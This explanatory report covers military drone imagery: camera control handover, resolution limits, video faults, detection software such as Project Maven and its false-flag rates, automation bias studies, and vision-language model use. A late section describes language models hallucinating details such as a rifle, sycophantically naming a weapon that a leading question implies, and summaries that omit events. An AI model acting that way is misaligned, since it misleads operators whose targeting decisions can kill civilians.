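At level 1 the receiving force sees the video late, and only if somebody relays it. Level 2 removes the relay, but the owner still decides where the camera points. Level 3 lets the receiving force point the camera, but the camera can't look in two directions at once. If a Canadian platoon borrows the camera of a Dutch drone to look over a ridge, a Dutch analyst who has been watching a courtyard can no longer see it. Unless somebody records when control of the camera changed, a later report that nobody left the house would wrongly include the minutes when nobody was watching.

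NATO states that compliance with STANAG 4586 "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability, and that the standard does not set operator skill requirements or procedures for sharing. It leaves these to the forces involved. Before a flight, the two forces need to agree who may take control of the camera, who may refuse, and how each tells the other that the handover has happened.

NATO issued a newer edition of STANAG 4586 in April 2017, and the U.S. Army (2026) still bases its drone control messages on that standard. The Army's latest specifications add a more robust handover process in which one station can handle several aircraft at once. This makes it easier to pass a drone between crews, but also to lose track of which crew controls it.

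### How much ground a pixel covers

The width of the view depends on its angle and on the distance from the camera to the ground:

width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

At 3,000 metres, a 1-degree view is about 52 metres wide, or 2.7 centimetres per pixel across 1,920 pixels. A 10-degree view is about 525 metres wide, or 27 centimetres per pixel.

The distance here is the length of the camera's line of sight. A drone 3,000 metres up, looking 30 degrees below the horizon, is 6,000 metres from what it films, so each pixel in the narrow view grows to cover 5.5 centimetres. Crews who use the drone's altitude as the viewing distance will expect more detail than they get.

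In the 1950s the American scientist John Johnson asked volunteers to look at scale models of vehicles and soldiers through night-vision equipment and worked out how much detail they needed for each task. He measured it in cycles, which are pairs of one dark and one light bar that a viewer can just tell apart across the target's narrowest side. Leachtenauer, in *Resolution Requirements And The Johnson Criteria Revisited* (2003), gives the averages for a 50% chance of success with military vehicles:

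| Task | Meaning | Cycles across the target | Pixels needed at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | It is a military vehicle | 1.0 | 2 |
| Recognition | It is a tank, a truck or an armoured carrier | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identification | It is a particular model | 6.4 | 13 |

A cycle takes at least two pixels, one for each bar. Johnson's own figure for recognising a standing soldier was 3.8 cycles, close to the average for vehicles.

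A person about 50 centimetres wide covers 18 pixels in the narrow view, or 9 cycles, which is more than twice what recognition requires. In the 10-degree view, the same person covers fewer than two pixels, or 0.9 of a cycle, so an operator has at best an even chance of noticing that something is there.

A 50% chance is a poor standard for a report that somebody may act on. The usual formula for other probabilities compares the cycles available (*N*) with the cycles needed for 50% (*N50*):

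probability = (*N* ÷ *N50*)^*E* ÷ (1 + (*N* ÷ *N50*)^*E*)

Leachtenauer notes that researchers have used different values for the exponent *E*, including 1.73 and 3.73. If 9.2 cycles are available and 4 are needed for a 50% chance of recognising the person, the chance is about 81% with an exponent of 1.73 and 96% with 3.73. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% takes 3.6 times as many cycles with the lower exponent and 1.8 times as many with the higher one. The narrow view is good enough for recognition with either exponent, but with the lower one about one judgement in five would be wrong.

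A rifle's body is 5 or 6 centimetres thick, or two pixels in the narrow view, and its barrel is thinner than one pixel. By Johnson's measure, two pixels make one cycle, which is only enough to notice a thin object in the man's hands, so a rifle would look much like a shovel handle.

Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, is more hopeful. He tested 17 observers on thermal images and found that they needed 2.5 line pairs across 24 centimetres to detect a handheld object, 3.5 to recognise it and 5 to identify it. Twenty-four centimetres is about the square root of a rifle's length times its thickness, so the measure takes the rifle's length into account. In the narrow view, 24 centimetres spans nearly nine pixels, or 4.4 line pairs, which by his thresholds is enough to recognise the object but not to identify it.

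His observers had unlimited time and chose from 13 possible answers, and he calls the values preliminary. An operator watching a walking man through a compressed feed has limited time and no list of answers to choose from. Together, the two methods suggest that a good viewer may sometimes be able to tell a rifle from a shovel in the narrow view, but not reliably enough to depend on.

All these figures hold only if every pixel carries real detail. Blur, haze, compression and bright sunshine on a tablet all reduce the number of cycles a viewer can make out. The camera maker Leonardo DRS stresses that the limit depends on both the camera and the observer. Compression degrades small targets most. H.264 works on blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, and the man in the narrow view is barely wider than one block. Details like the thin, faint line in his hands are the first an encoder drops.

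### Three choices and their costs

Zooming in gives enough detail for recognition but cuts out the surroundings. A viewer with a 52-metre window can see two men carrying something heavy, but not the clinic they came from at the end of the street. A wide view shows the clinic, the road and everyone's movements, but people appear as specks. A crew can start wide to learn what is normal in the area, zoom in to answer a specific question, and zoom out again before reporting. Two drones, or two cameras on one aircraft, can provide both views at once but need two watchers.

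If the link can't carry full resolution at the full frame rate, the crew has to reduce one or the other. Dropping from 30 frames a second to 10 leaves three times as many bits for each frame, so still objects look cleaner. But a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second jumps 1.5 metres between frames instead of half a metre, and a quick action, such as handing over a bag, may appear in only a few frames. At one frame a second, the vehicle would appear only three or four times as it crossed the narrow view. The Range Commanders Council considers a lower frame rate effective for scenes that change slowly, but warns that it can make compression less efficient when there is a lot of movement, because each frame differs more from the last.

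Reducing the resolution keeps movement smooth but makes recognition harder. Standard-definition video is 720 pixels wide, and the US DOD's normal rate for it in H.264 is 3 megabits a second, which a 5-megabit link carries easily. Each pixel in the narrow view then covers 7.3 centimetres, so the person spans seven pixels, or 3.4 cycles, and falls below the threshold for recognition. If the object of interest stays in the middle of the frame, cropping the edges is often better because it keeps both the detail and the smooth movement.

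The choice between a daylight and a thermal camera affects how much detail the crew can see, as well as whether they can work at night. Heat radiation has a much longer wavelength than visible light, so a lens of the same shape blurs it more. The Range Commanders Council gives the radius of the smallest possible spot for a typical lens as 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre in visible light and 20 in the mid-wave infrared band that many thermal cameras use. With a lens 10 centimetres across, the blur at 3,000 metres is about 2 centimetres in visible light and 15 centimetres in the mid-wave infrared. At that distance the thermal camera can resolve little more than three cycles across a person, however many pixels it has, and the crew would have to come within about 2,500 metres to get four.

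A thermal camera also loses colour, lettering and most of what lies behind window glass. It commonly records more than 16,000 levels of heat, but the usual video formats keep only 256, so the conversion may hide the warmth of a person next to a burning vehicle. However, a thermal camera works in the dark, and heat haze disturbs its picture less. According to the Range Commanders Council's figures, air turbulence is over ten times worse in visible light than in mid-wave infrared. The thermal picture may therefore be better on a hot afternoon at long range.

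### The picture is always late

Compression, the radio link, decoding and each relay add delay. If the total delay is two seconds, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second has moved 30 metres from where it appears on the screen.

In the narrow view, the edge of the frame is only 26 metres from the centre. Imagery takes two seconds to reach the operator, so if the camera is still, a moving vehicle shown in the middle of the screen has already left the frame. When the operator pans after it, the command takes time to arrive and the result takes another two seconds to appear, so the operator tends to overshoot and swing back. Widening the view before the vehicle sets off avoids this problem, and tracking software on the aircraft can follow the vehicle without waiting for commands from the ground.

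Adding 30 metres to the vehicle's position corrects the error only on a straight road at a steady speed. A person on foot moves about 3 metres during the same delay, which is enough to go through a door.

Viewers who receive the imagery by different routes also see different moments. Suppose the operator's picture is one second old and the commander's is five seconds old. The commander sees a man in the gateway and asks about him, but the operator's newer picture shows an empty gateway, so the operator says nobody is there. If both screens show the aircraft's time stamp, the commander can avoid this confusion by asking about the man in the gateway at 14:32:10. Anyone can also measure the delay by comparing the stamp with an accurate clock.

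Some viewing programs, including the one Coffman examined, let people rewind live video. This helps them check an uncertain sighting, but the screen needs an obvious mark when it is showing earlier footage.

### Faults and how they show on the screen

| Fault | What the viewer sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | A clear picture in which nothing moves | Move the camera slightly and wait out the usual delay |
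| Stale video | Normal movement, but troops on the radio describe events before they appear | Compare the aircraft's time stamp with an accurate clock |
| Compression artefacts | Square blocks, smears, grass turned to flat colour, worst during a pan | Hold the camera still and wait for a complete frame |
| Mismatched position data | A good picture, while the map marker trails behind the camera or sits in the wrong field | Point the camera at a road junction with a known position |
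| Jammed video link | Blocks, jerks and freezes in digital video, or snow in analogue video | Look for a strong signal with a poor picture, and ask nearby crews |
| Jammed or deceived navigation | A good picture, while the aircraft's position jumps, drifts or stays fixed | Compare the ground in the picture with the map |
| Feed that only one person can see | A perfect picture on one screen and nothing on the others | Ask a second viewer to read out the time stamp |

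A frozen frame is the most dangerous fault because it can pass for a live view of a quiet scene. An empty street at night looks the same live or frozen, so an operator may report ten quiet minutes when the video had stopped. The time stamp doesn't always reveal the fault, because metadata can travel separately from the pictures and the clock may keep running over a frozen image. The crew can test the whole chain, from command to picture, by moving the camera. The time before the picture shifts is the full round-trip delay.

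The display software should make a frozen picture obvious. STANAG 4586 distinguishes an advisory, which the crew should know about but need not act on at once, from a warning, which calls for immediate action to prevent outcomes such as mission failure. A picture that freezes during surveillance of a house should trigger a warning, and dimming the image and printing its age across it would be hard to miss. A buyer can test this on the ground by disconnecting the antenna and timing how long the old frame stays on screen unmarked.

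Compression artefacts can add things to a picture as well as remove them. If the data that should update one patch of the frame never arrives, the patch keeps its old content. A man who has walked away may still appear beside the gate, and an operator counting people can count too many. JPEG 2000, which the Range Commanders Council recommends considering for high-resolution imagery, produces ripples around sharp edges where H.264 produces blocks. Viewers should know which kind of damage their system produces, or they may mistake a ripple beside a wall for a cable or a shallow trench.

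Jamming of the video link shows in the picture. If the picture worsens slowly as the drone flies away and the signal weakens, distance or a hill is a more likely cause than jamming. If the receiver shows a strong signal and the picture still breaks up, something else is probably transmitting on the same frequency. Jammed navigation is easier to miss because the video may stay flawless while every position the crew reports is wrong. In either case, the crew should treat the last good frame and the last trustworthy position as old information, labeled with the time.

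When only one person can see a drone's feed, nothing on that person's screen shows that others can't. The cause may be a video format that other systems can't read, a classified network that the next unit can't join, or a tablet with no onward connection. When NATO drafted the third edition of STANAG 4586, most drone systems were what it called "stove pipe" systems, with their own links and formats, so imagery mostly reached users indirectly.

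Opening the feed to everyone also lets the enemy watch it. In 2008 and 2009, American forces in Iraq found Predator drone video on militants' laptops. The downlink was unencrypted, and cheap software could record it. Encryption keeps the enemy out but also shuts out allies who lack the key, so the operator should check their access before take-off. If no second viewer can get the video during a flight, the operator can send a still image with its time and position, and should say that nobody else has seen the rest of the video.

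## Reading the imagery by eye and with detection software

Once a clear, recent picture reaches the ground, a trained viewer works out what it shows mainly by comparing the scene with how it looked before. Detection software compares shapes in the picture with thousands of labelled examples, but it doesn't determine what the people shown are doing.

### Comparing the ground with the last flight

The crews that the TAF manager described to RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 compare each flight with the last because a field seen from the air contains hundreds of dark patches. A newcomer can't tell which of them matter, but someone who saw the field yesterday only has to find the new one.

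The two pictures have to be comparable. A bank lit by low sun from the east in the morning can look like a ditch in the evening, when the light comes from the west. A crew avoids many false changes by flying at a similar hour, height and angle, or by choosing an older recording made in similar conditions. Rain and farming also change the ground, so the viewer has to consider what caused a change.

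A tracked vehicle leaves two ribbed strips and tears up the soil where it turns. Where the tracks end is often more informative than their shape, because tracks that enter a tree line and don't come out suggest that something is still there. Newly dug soil is usually damp, so it looks darker than its surroundings. The contrast fades as the soil dries, which gives a rough idea of when it was dug. Loosened soil can also show up on a thermal camera because it warms and cools at a different rate from packed soil.

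On a thermal camera at night, cows and compost heaps stand out as clearly as dugouts and groups of infantry. Vehicles also stay warm after their engines stop, so a bright bonnet doesn't prove that the vehicle is about to leave. The TAF manager describes day and night flights as complementary because crews study the terrain by day and find what is active in it after dark. A crew can mark each warm spot at night and check the same coordinates in a daylight recording, which may show that an apparent dugout is a cowshed.

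The command-post analysts check for changes that a tired operator missed. They can pause and replay the video, which the operator can't do without missing live footage. In 2016 C4ISRNET described tools for scrolling back from an event to find its source or an escape route. If a mortar fires from a yard, the previous hour's recording may show who carried it in. The TAF manager gives no count of how often the analysts catch something.

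### Learning what is normal

By comparing imagery over several weeks, the analyst learns a place's ordinary activity, which soldiers call the "pattern of life". It includes when the shop opens, which courtyards hold vehicles overnight and how many people walk to prayers. An analyst who knows this pattern can notice an empty market on a market day. The record should cover at least two full weeks, since one that runs only from Monday to Thursday misses Friday's routine, and a handover note should give its dates. Departures from routine can also have innocent causes, such as a funeral, a holiday or the sound of the drone itself.

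Some signs are stronger evidence than others. Suppose soldiers are hiding in 10 of the 100 abandoned houses in a sector, and past searches found fresh tracks at 8 in 10 houses where soldiers were hiding, but also at 3 in 10 where they weren't, because dogs, looters and returning owners leave tracks too.

- Occupied houses with tracks: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- Empty houses with tracks: 90 × 0.3 = 27

Of the 35 houses with tracks, 8 contain soldiers. Tracks therefore raise the probability that a house contains soldiers from 10% to 23%, but a house with tracks still probably contains none.

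Suppose that a small pile of cut wood in the yard, one of the signs Oleksiy's brigade looks for, appears at 6 in 10 occupied houses and 1 in 10 empty ones. Of the houses with tracks, about 4.8 occupied and 2.7 empty ones would also have wood, so the probability rises to 64%. Wood is the better sign because it is six times as common at occupied houses as at empty ones, while tracks are less than three times as common. The calculation assumes that the two signs occur independently, but an owner who has moved back in leaves both, so the true figure would be lower.

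Few crews have such counts. A unit whose soldiers later search some of the houses can collect the counts by recording which signs the crew reported and what the soldiers found.

### What the camera showed and what the viewer concluded

Statements about an image combine what it directly shows with what the viewer infers. The two are easy to confuse because an experienced analyst reaches a conclusion almost as quickly as an observation.

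| On the screen | What someone might write | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults put a long object in a pickup | Fighters loading a weapon | A pipe, a ladder or tent poles |
| A man digs beside a road for ten minutes | A man burying a bomb | A blocked drain or a dead animal |
| Six men sit in a courtyard, with no women or children in view | A military meeting | A family visit, with the women indoors |
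| A warm patch lies under netting | A hidden vehicle | A generator, or goats in the shade |

Analysts can write the observation first, with its time and place, and then the conclusion, with a word for how likely it is. For example, an analyst might write, "14:32, two adults place a thin object about two metres long in a pickup. Possibly a weapon." A colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can still use the observation, which would be lost if the note said only "fighters loading a weapon".

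Statements about absence need the same care. A viewer who writes "there are no children" instead of "I saw no children" has gone from an observation to a conclusion that requires a view inside every room, under every tree and behind the wall. Viewers' expectations also affect what they write, a tendency called confirmation bias, which the next section covers.

### How software marks an image

To make detection software, people draw boxes round objects in a large set of images and label each box. A program then adjusts its internal settings until its boxes match theirs. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training one algorithm takes about 10,000 accurately labelled images. The article reviews a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video.

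For each frame of new video, the program produces a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90% probability only if someone has compared the scores with the truth on similar imagery and corrected them. Otherwise the scores only rank the boxes. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the display hides every box that scores below it.

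Because the detection software treats each frame separately, it may find a van in one frame and lose it in the next. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviews Manson, who says that early Maven marks flickered on and off for this reason, and that the software also marked almost everything. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. A developer can steady the display by requiring a detection in several frames in a row, but the software may then miss a man who crosses a gap in a wall in half a second.

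The shape of the mark also matters. The Maven team had to choose between a box, which leaves the object visible, and a coloured blob, which could keep a viewer from seeing whether a person had a weapon on their shoulder.

### Why most of the flags can be false

Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects in a day, including cars, sheds, trailers and haystacks, and 50 of them are military vehicles. The software detects 90% of those vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

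- True flags: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- False flags: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

Of the 244 flags, 45 (18%) correctly mark military vehicles, although both of the software's rates sound good. Ordinary objects outnumber military ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on ordinary objects produces more flags than a high success rate on military ones.

An accuracy figure can hide this completely. The software classified 9,796 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

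Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Military objects found | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 49 | 995 | 1 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 5 | 18% |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |

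The best detection threshold depends on what happens after the software flags something. If the operator only uses a flag to decide where to point the camera next, a false one wastes a few seconds, so a low threshold makes sense. False flags do far more harm when they put labels on a map that other units use. A rescue team looking for one missing person may accept a thousand false flags if it has people to look at them.

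A threshold that works in one place can fail in another, even if the software performs the same in both. On a front-line road where half of the 10,000 objects are military, the middle threshold gives 4,500 true flags and 100 false ones, so 98% of flags are right. Over the town behind the lines in the example, only 18% are right. A buyer who watches a demonstration on a range full of tanks will learn little about how many false flags to expect over a town.

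Having a person check each flag reduces the number of false flags but does not eliminate them. Suppose the reviewer confirms nine in ten of the true flags and rejects nine in ten of the false ones. About 40 true flags and 20 false ones get through, so a third of the approved flags are still wrong. At 15 seconds a flag, the review also takes an hour.

Comparing new imagery with the last flight's can reduce the crew's workload. If the software flags the same farm trailer every morning, the crew can mark it as known and hide the flag. Somebody could later park a real vehicle in the trailer's place, so the flag should reappear when the image of that spot changes.

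### Project Maven in service

According to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, Maven was initially meant to search and sort the full-motion video that the armed forces had too few analysts to watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls one case in which five people stared at a single drone feed all day and still missed a lot.

Early accounts of the software's performance seem to conflict. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, a week after its first trials the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor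 helped them get some benefit from it, more than half of its detections were wrong. These accounts could both be true because, as the base-rate example shows, software can find most of the objects it is looking for even when most of its flags are false.

The best-known comparison with human viewers comes from Bloomberg and predates the current software. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

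Human viewers may not keep their lead, because developers can retrain software. Manson describes the Americans doing so overnight in 2022 to help find the Russian columns near Kyiv. These figures show that a performance figure applies only to the place and season in which it was measured. A crew that moves from dry steppe to snowy forest should treat its software as untested until someone has counted its errors there.

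The figures officials have published since then are about speed and scale. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, which combines drone video with satellite images, maps and intelligence reports. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer, and every Marine command has been able to get access since October. Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, or about one every three minutes, but they don't say how many were misidentified.

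Manson also reports, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), that adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. Checking 5,000 targets for five minutes each would take 52 eight-hour shifts, so a command processing that many either has a very large staff or spends much less than five minutes on each.

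One second-hand figure for the later software is less favourable. According to *The world this wiki*, a site of short summaries, Maven still made about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If that is right, one pass over 100 square kilometres would produce about a thousand false detections.

### When the software finds what people missed

Maven has also caught what people missed. During a live American raid early in its use, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. Manson writes that even sceptics on the project then began to change their minds. For troops on the ground, one such detection may justify many false alarms.

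A second case shows the limits of detection. In October 2019, American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most of the surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human viewers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

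The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Even by his account, the software correctly marked a vehicle. Someone still had to work out who was in it and why it was on that road, and a commander in the middle of a raid had very little time to do so. Software that finds more vehicles gives people more of these questions to answer, often when they have little time.

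Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths would not by itself prove that the software caused them, since the number and kind of strikes also change from year to year, but the burden of proof is on those who claim a benefit. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who believes that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021. The crew in Kabul had already found the car and was following it. Better detection might have revealed more people near it, but the fatal error was misjudging what the driver was doing.

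### Ukraine, the US Army and the war with Iran

CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. Ukraine's Delta system takes in live drone video along with reports from sound sensors, commercial satellites and civilians who write to a chatbot, so an analyst can check a flagged vehicle against a source that doesn't depend on the same camera.

The TAF manager describes the software as a safety net for tired operators. It highlights objects whose outline resembles a vehicle or a camouflaged position. Software on central servers also searches the video from many aircraft for patterns, such as the movement of columns and supplies. These are a manufacturer's claims, and neither he nor CSIS gives an error rate. Decoys copy the outlines of real equipment, so the software may flag a wooden howitzer and miss a real gun under a good camouflage net.

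The US Army calls its version aided target recognition. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, announced in October 2026 that it had tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it to drone missions. The Army trains its models on images from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. It also plans a live flight test in Arizona. The announcement contains no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how the software compares with a soldier looking at the same picture.

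Running the software on the aircraft would let it keep working when the aircraft loses its link. Manson found that American attempts to do this on autonomous drones had not succeeded. Manufacturers preferred their own algorithms, the software arrived late, and spray on the lens could interrupt tracking in trials at sea.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that AI tools were helping analysts in the war with Iran to process full-motion video and share the results "in seconds, rather than what could take hours". Military Times also quotes him on a separate tool that moved highly classified warnings to drone crews in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes, with people "on the loop". He said the command had data indicating that this tool had saved aircraft. That is plausible for warnings about missile batteries, because a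 crew loses little by avoiding a false threat. Speed is more dangerous when the output is a label on a house, and Conley gave no error rate for the video analysis.

### Why people accept a wrong mark

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a viewer accepts a wrong flag, and errors of omission, in which a viewer overlooks a vehicle because the software didn't flag it. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, the officer was an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first and had little way to see why the machine had flagged anything.

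One anecdote can't show how common this is. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested it in *What is Human in Judgment*, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

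The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After they answered, a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually gave its own answer, and they could keep or change theirs. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

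In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed for a correct answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that 8.3% of the cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed that advice.

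Military education may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

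The experiment also appears to show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues counted it in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but that count almost certainly includes rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The cadets had 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly half of them, or 258. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 rejections in these rounds, yet people who could identify most of the aircraft unaided are very unlikely to have rejected nine correct answers in ten. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

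Real aversion does occur, and it can be deadly. Their example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven also rejected a machine, but with better reason.

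The cadets' low rate probably doesn't mean that a trained drone crew has little to fear from automation bias. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, while Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Software is harder to doubt when it has been reliable. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to overlook an aircraft that the software had failed to flag. Those errors may be the more common kind for someone watching hours of video.

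Experts may be less prone to automation bias when a task matches their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no knowledge or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would offend again. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that matched their own work, and the studies of that kind that did find it found much weaker evidence. People check more carefully when the result matters to them. Analysts have that motive, but an analyst with 200 flags to clear before the end of a shift has less time to check each one.

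### A first reading, an honest score and a reason to check

One remedy is to require people to record their own reading before they see the software's. Kahn and colleagues did this with every participant in their experiment, and showed them their first answer again before they decided whether to change it. Because nobody saw the advice first, we can't tell from the results how much the step helped. There are still good reasons for it. A person who has written "car, parked" has to explain to themselves why the software's "armoured vehicle" is better, and any disagreement between the two leaves a record.

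Crews can't judge a whole feed before seeing the software's output, since the software's purpose is to direct attention to places where nobody is looking. They can, however, judge each flag this way. The display could mark the spot and hide the software's label and score until the viewer has typed their own label. At ten seconds a flag, the 244 flags in the example would take about 41 minutes. A unit without that time could do this only for labels that will be sent outside the ground control station.

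Showing a confidence score has a weaker record. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The adviser described as well tested was right no more often in the experiment, so the label gave no information about the aircraft the cadets were judging. Outside the experiment, following a better-tested adviser is sensible.

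A score on a screen can mislead in the same way. If software moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines becomes less accurate but keeps giving scores of 0.9, the viewers who trust scores most will make the most mistakes. A unit could instead show a figure from its own records, such as "over this terrain last month, 3 in 10 flags like this were right". Reviewers would have to log their rejections as well as their approvals, and there would have to be enough flags for the fraction to be reliable.

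The software's reasons for a detection help when the viewer can check them against the picture. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A caption that reads "tracked chassis detected" only repeats the claim, and it may persuade a viewer who would have doubted a box with no caption. An enlarged image of the object beside an image of the same spot from the previous flight gives the viewer something to examine. A short list of things the software has mistaken for this class before, such as haystacks, lets the viewer check for those too.

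These remedies all concern what the software flags. To avoid overlooking what it fails to mark, the crew can check a sample of unmarked frames and turn the boxes off for a few minutes at a time. Otherwise people gradually come to look where the marks are.

### When the software writes a sentence

In 2016 a vendor told C4ISRNET that operators would soon be able to search six hours of video for the moments when someone got out of a car. Vision-language models now make such searches practical. One part of the model converts an image into numbers, and a language model uses them to write text, so the system can answer a question about a scene or summarise a flight. Unlike a detector, which is limited to the classes in its training set, it can name things that nobody listed in advance.

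Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, put a vision-language model between an operator and a simulated drone searching for casualties. The model interpreted the mission, summarised its status and suggested actions, while the autopilot flew the drone and a person supervised. Seven participants each tried the ordinary screens and the assisted version, for about five minutes of actual work. They rated the assisted version lower for mental demand, effort and frustration, and rated the assistant highly for trust and clarity.

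These ratings describe how the work felt to seven people. Saha and colleagues didn't measure whether they understood the situation better or whether the summaries were correct. High trust after five minutes is a mixed result, because the participants had little chance to learn when the assistant was wrong. Lower effort could mean that the model did tedious work well, or that people stopped checking.

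Describing a scene in words also introduces errors that drawing boxes doesn't. Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating things with no basis in their input. If software draws a false box, the viewer can look inside it and see a bush. A sentence such as "A man with a rifle stands near the gate" doesn't mark a place to check, and the man's hands may span only three pixels, too few to show a rifle.

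Models also tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with whoever asks. An operator who types "What weapon is he carrying?" implies that there is a weapon, so the model may name one even if the image shows none. GZERO Media, drawing on Manson's reporting, says the US military knows about both problems and doesn't yet have sufficient fixes. The operator can reduce the risk by asking "What, if anything, is in his hands?" and by accepting "can't tell" as a normal answer.

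Fluent prose also mixes observation with conclusion, which analysts spend months learning to keep apart. "Two men are guarding the entrance" combines an observation (two men near a door) with a guess about their purpose, without marking which is which. A unit can instruct the model to leave out words about intent, but some will probably slip through, so a person still has to check for them.

A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. A model that reduces an hour of video to four sentences has to select what seems important, and it may omit a child who crossed the yard at 14:10. Someone who reads only the summary won't know to look. The safest way to use these models is therefore to index the recording, with a time and a link to the relevant frames in every sentence. A reader who doubts that two men were "guarding" a door can then check whether the frames show them only standing near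 it.

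## Passing on what was seen and deciding what to do

Most people who act on drone imagery never see it. They rely on a short description, and each person who passes it on may shorten it further or make it sound more certain.

### Who sees the picture and who hears about it

Sukh Bhela, a California police sergeant who has flown drones and commanded incidents, described in 2026 how information from a drone gets a little older and less accurate each time someone relays it. For example, a suspect has barricaded himself in a house. Within 90 seconds a drone shows the suspect, the fence and a neighbour watering his lawn, but only the pilot can see them. The pilot describes the scene over a crowded radio channel to the incident commander, who repeats a version to the arrest team, and someone briefs arriving officers on a version of that.

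Words that express doubt, such as "possibly", are especially easy to lose because a sentence still sounds complete without them. If each relay drops the word one time in five, it survives three relays about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). When a relay drops it, the people at the end can't tell that the statement began as a guess.

Bhela wants agencies to send the video to the command post and name one person to watch it there. This "watcher" stands beside the commander and knows the plan and the latest intelligence. When the pilot says the suspect is moving west along the fence, for example, the watcher tells the commander that the suspect is heading for an unguarded gap. The watcher reports "no change" every few minutes and speaks up at once when something happens. Somebody also announces where the camera should be pointed, so that the watcher notices if it drifts. Each important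 observation leads to an order, an update for everyone, or a decision to set it aside.

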